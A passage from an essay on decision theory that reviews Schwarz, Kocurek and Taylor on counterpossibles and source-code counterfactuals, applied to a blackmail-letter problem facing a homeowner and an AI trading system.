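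A trader like this could keep an owner paying whenever she gets a letter, by betting that a refusal would bring some further catastrophe. The fault would be in how she learns, and it could make her choose wrongly between any two options, even without a predictor. Exploration is the usual remedy, but LICDT explores and still pays because its experiments give it a biased sample.

### Supposing a different owner

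Schwarz thinks that supporters of FDT create problems for themselves by supposing mathematical falsehoods. If supposition works as in a proof by contradiction, anything follows from such a falsehood, even that a box in Newcomb's problem contains a round square. He also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would obey the laws of probability, since she would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her supposition is false. Finally, it is unclear how much a supposition about FDT in general would change. If the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to this letter, she may also have to suppose that it gives different answers to other problems. She might then choose an act because of the benefits of some unrelated choice.

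He suggests instead that the agent suppose she is the kind of person who chooses the act. This is an ordinary contingent supposition, since people of both kinds could exist. The termite programs make it easy to carry out. The owner can put a procedure that pays in place of S and run both programs, then do the same with a procedure that refuses. She gets the four results in the table without having to suppose, impossibly, that one procedure gives two answers.

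In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek examines when this substitution is legitimate. He accepts CDT, but argues that FDT needs counterpossibles less often than its supporters and critics believe. The phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" can refer to the particular function she actually uses, which couldn't have given a different output. It can also refer to whatever function she uses in the situation under discussion, as "the mayor" can refer to whoever holds the office. In the second sense, her algorithm could easily have given a different output, because she could have had a different algorithm.

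According to Kocurek, the two readings coincide only for an agent who is certain that she would still have the same algorithm if its output had been different. Few people are in this position, because few know their own decision procedure, but an AI system that can read its source code might be. The homeowner can therefore use the harmless reading, but the difficulty may be real for the trading system in Soares and Fallenstein's original version of the letter.

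Kocurek thinks counterpossibles are manageable even then. He replies to Schwarz's worry about probability by distinguishing an agent's words from the words a theorist uses to describe her. Logicians who reject the rule that every statement is either true or false may be less than certain of "A or not A" as they understand "not", but a theorist who understands "not" in the classical way can still describe their beliefs with ordinary probabilities. Similarly, someone who supposes an impossibility may be reinterpreting the words that express it, and can then reason about what would be true under the new interpretation. Kocurek acknowledges that this is not a complete theory, since there are a vast number of interpretations to choose from. He suggests that AI systems might learn from experience which ways of supposing the impossible lead to good results.

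### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor wants to do without logically impossible worlds. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and later confirms by simulation that this code always outputs X. The robot still feels that it could have taken action Y. That seems to require a world in which the same code outputs Y, but there is no such world.

One of her solutions is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider statements of the form "if I do this, that follows" and choose the act with the best guaranteed result. These statements are useful only while it is uncertain, because once it knows that it did X, every statement beginning "if I do Y", where Y is a different act, is trivially true. If it becomes certain too early, it may conclude that any other act would be disastrous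 and do what it expected to do.

This view seems to support paying, though Taylor doesn't apply it to the letter. She says it leads naturally to a theory on which the agent updates on its observations. An owner who has seen the letter is guaranteed to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she would pay, as Eve does. Taylor objects to the view because agents with different knowledge will disagree about whether an act was good. She now prefers her other solution.

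On that solution, the robot's source code depends on its policy. If it had taken action Y, it would have had different code and would have seen that code when it looked. This removes the contradiction and therefore the spurious proofs, because a proof that the actual code outputs X doesn't apply to a world where the robot has other code. The robot doesn't update on its observations when it chooses, so this view leads to a form of UDT. A trading system that considered paying the researcher would suppose that he had found different code and forecast a payment. He would then have written only if there was no scandal.

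The commenter who doubted that a prior could replace reasoning also worries that imagining the system with different code means imagining other changes to the world, since its programmers must have had some reason to write it differently. In the commenter's example, an agent has learned over many rounds that going left earns 10 and going right earns 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world in which it was built to go right despite that experience. That world might be so unlike ours that going right earns 100 there, and the agent might go right for that reason. Taylor replies that it is stranger still to suppose that a perfect maximiser would choose the worse path. She expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, because both let an agent's choice bear on what sort of agent it is.

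That resemblance could matter to someone who receives the letter. Suppose that designers who write a trading system that pays also tend to invest in more reliable companies. Supposing that the system had the paying code would then lower the chance of a scandal. But the entire scandal risk is worth only $0.6 million, and being disposed to pay costs about $100 million, so the system would still refuse. A small correlation could make the homeowner pay, however. If people with a payer's temperament had termites 9.9% of the time instead of 10%, the expected savings would slightly exceed the money they give the predictor, and an owner who reasoned this way would pay. She refuses only if she can assume that her temperament is unrelated to the builders, the soil and the insects.
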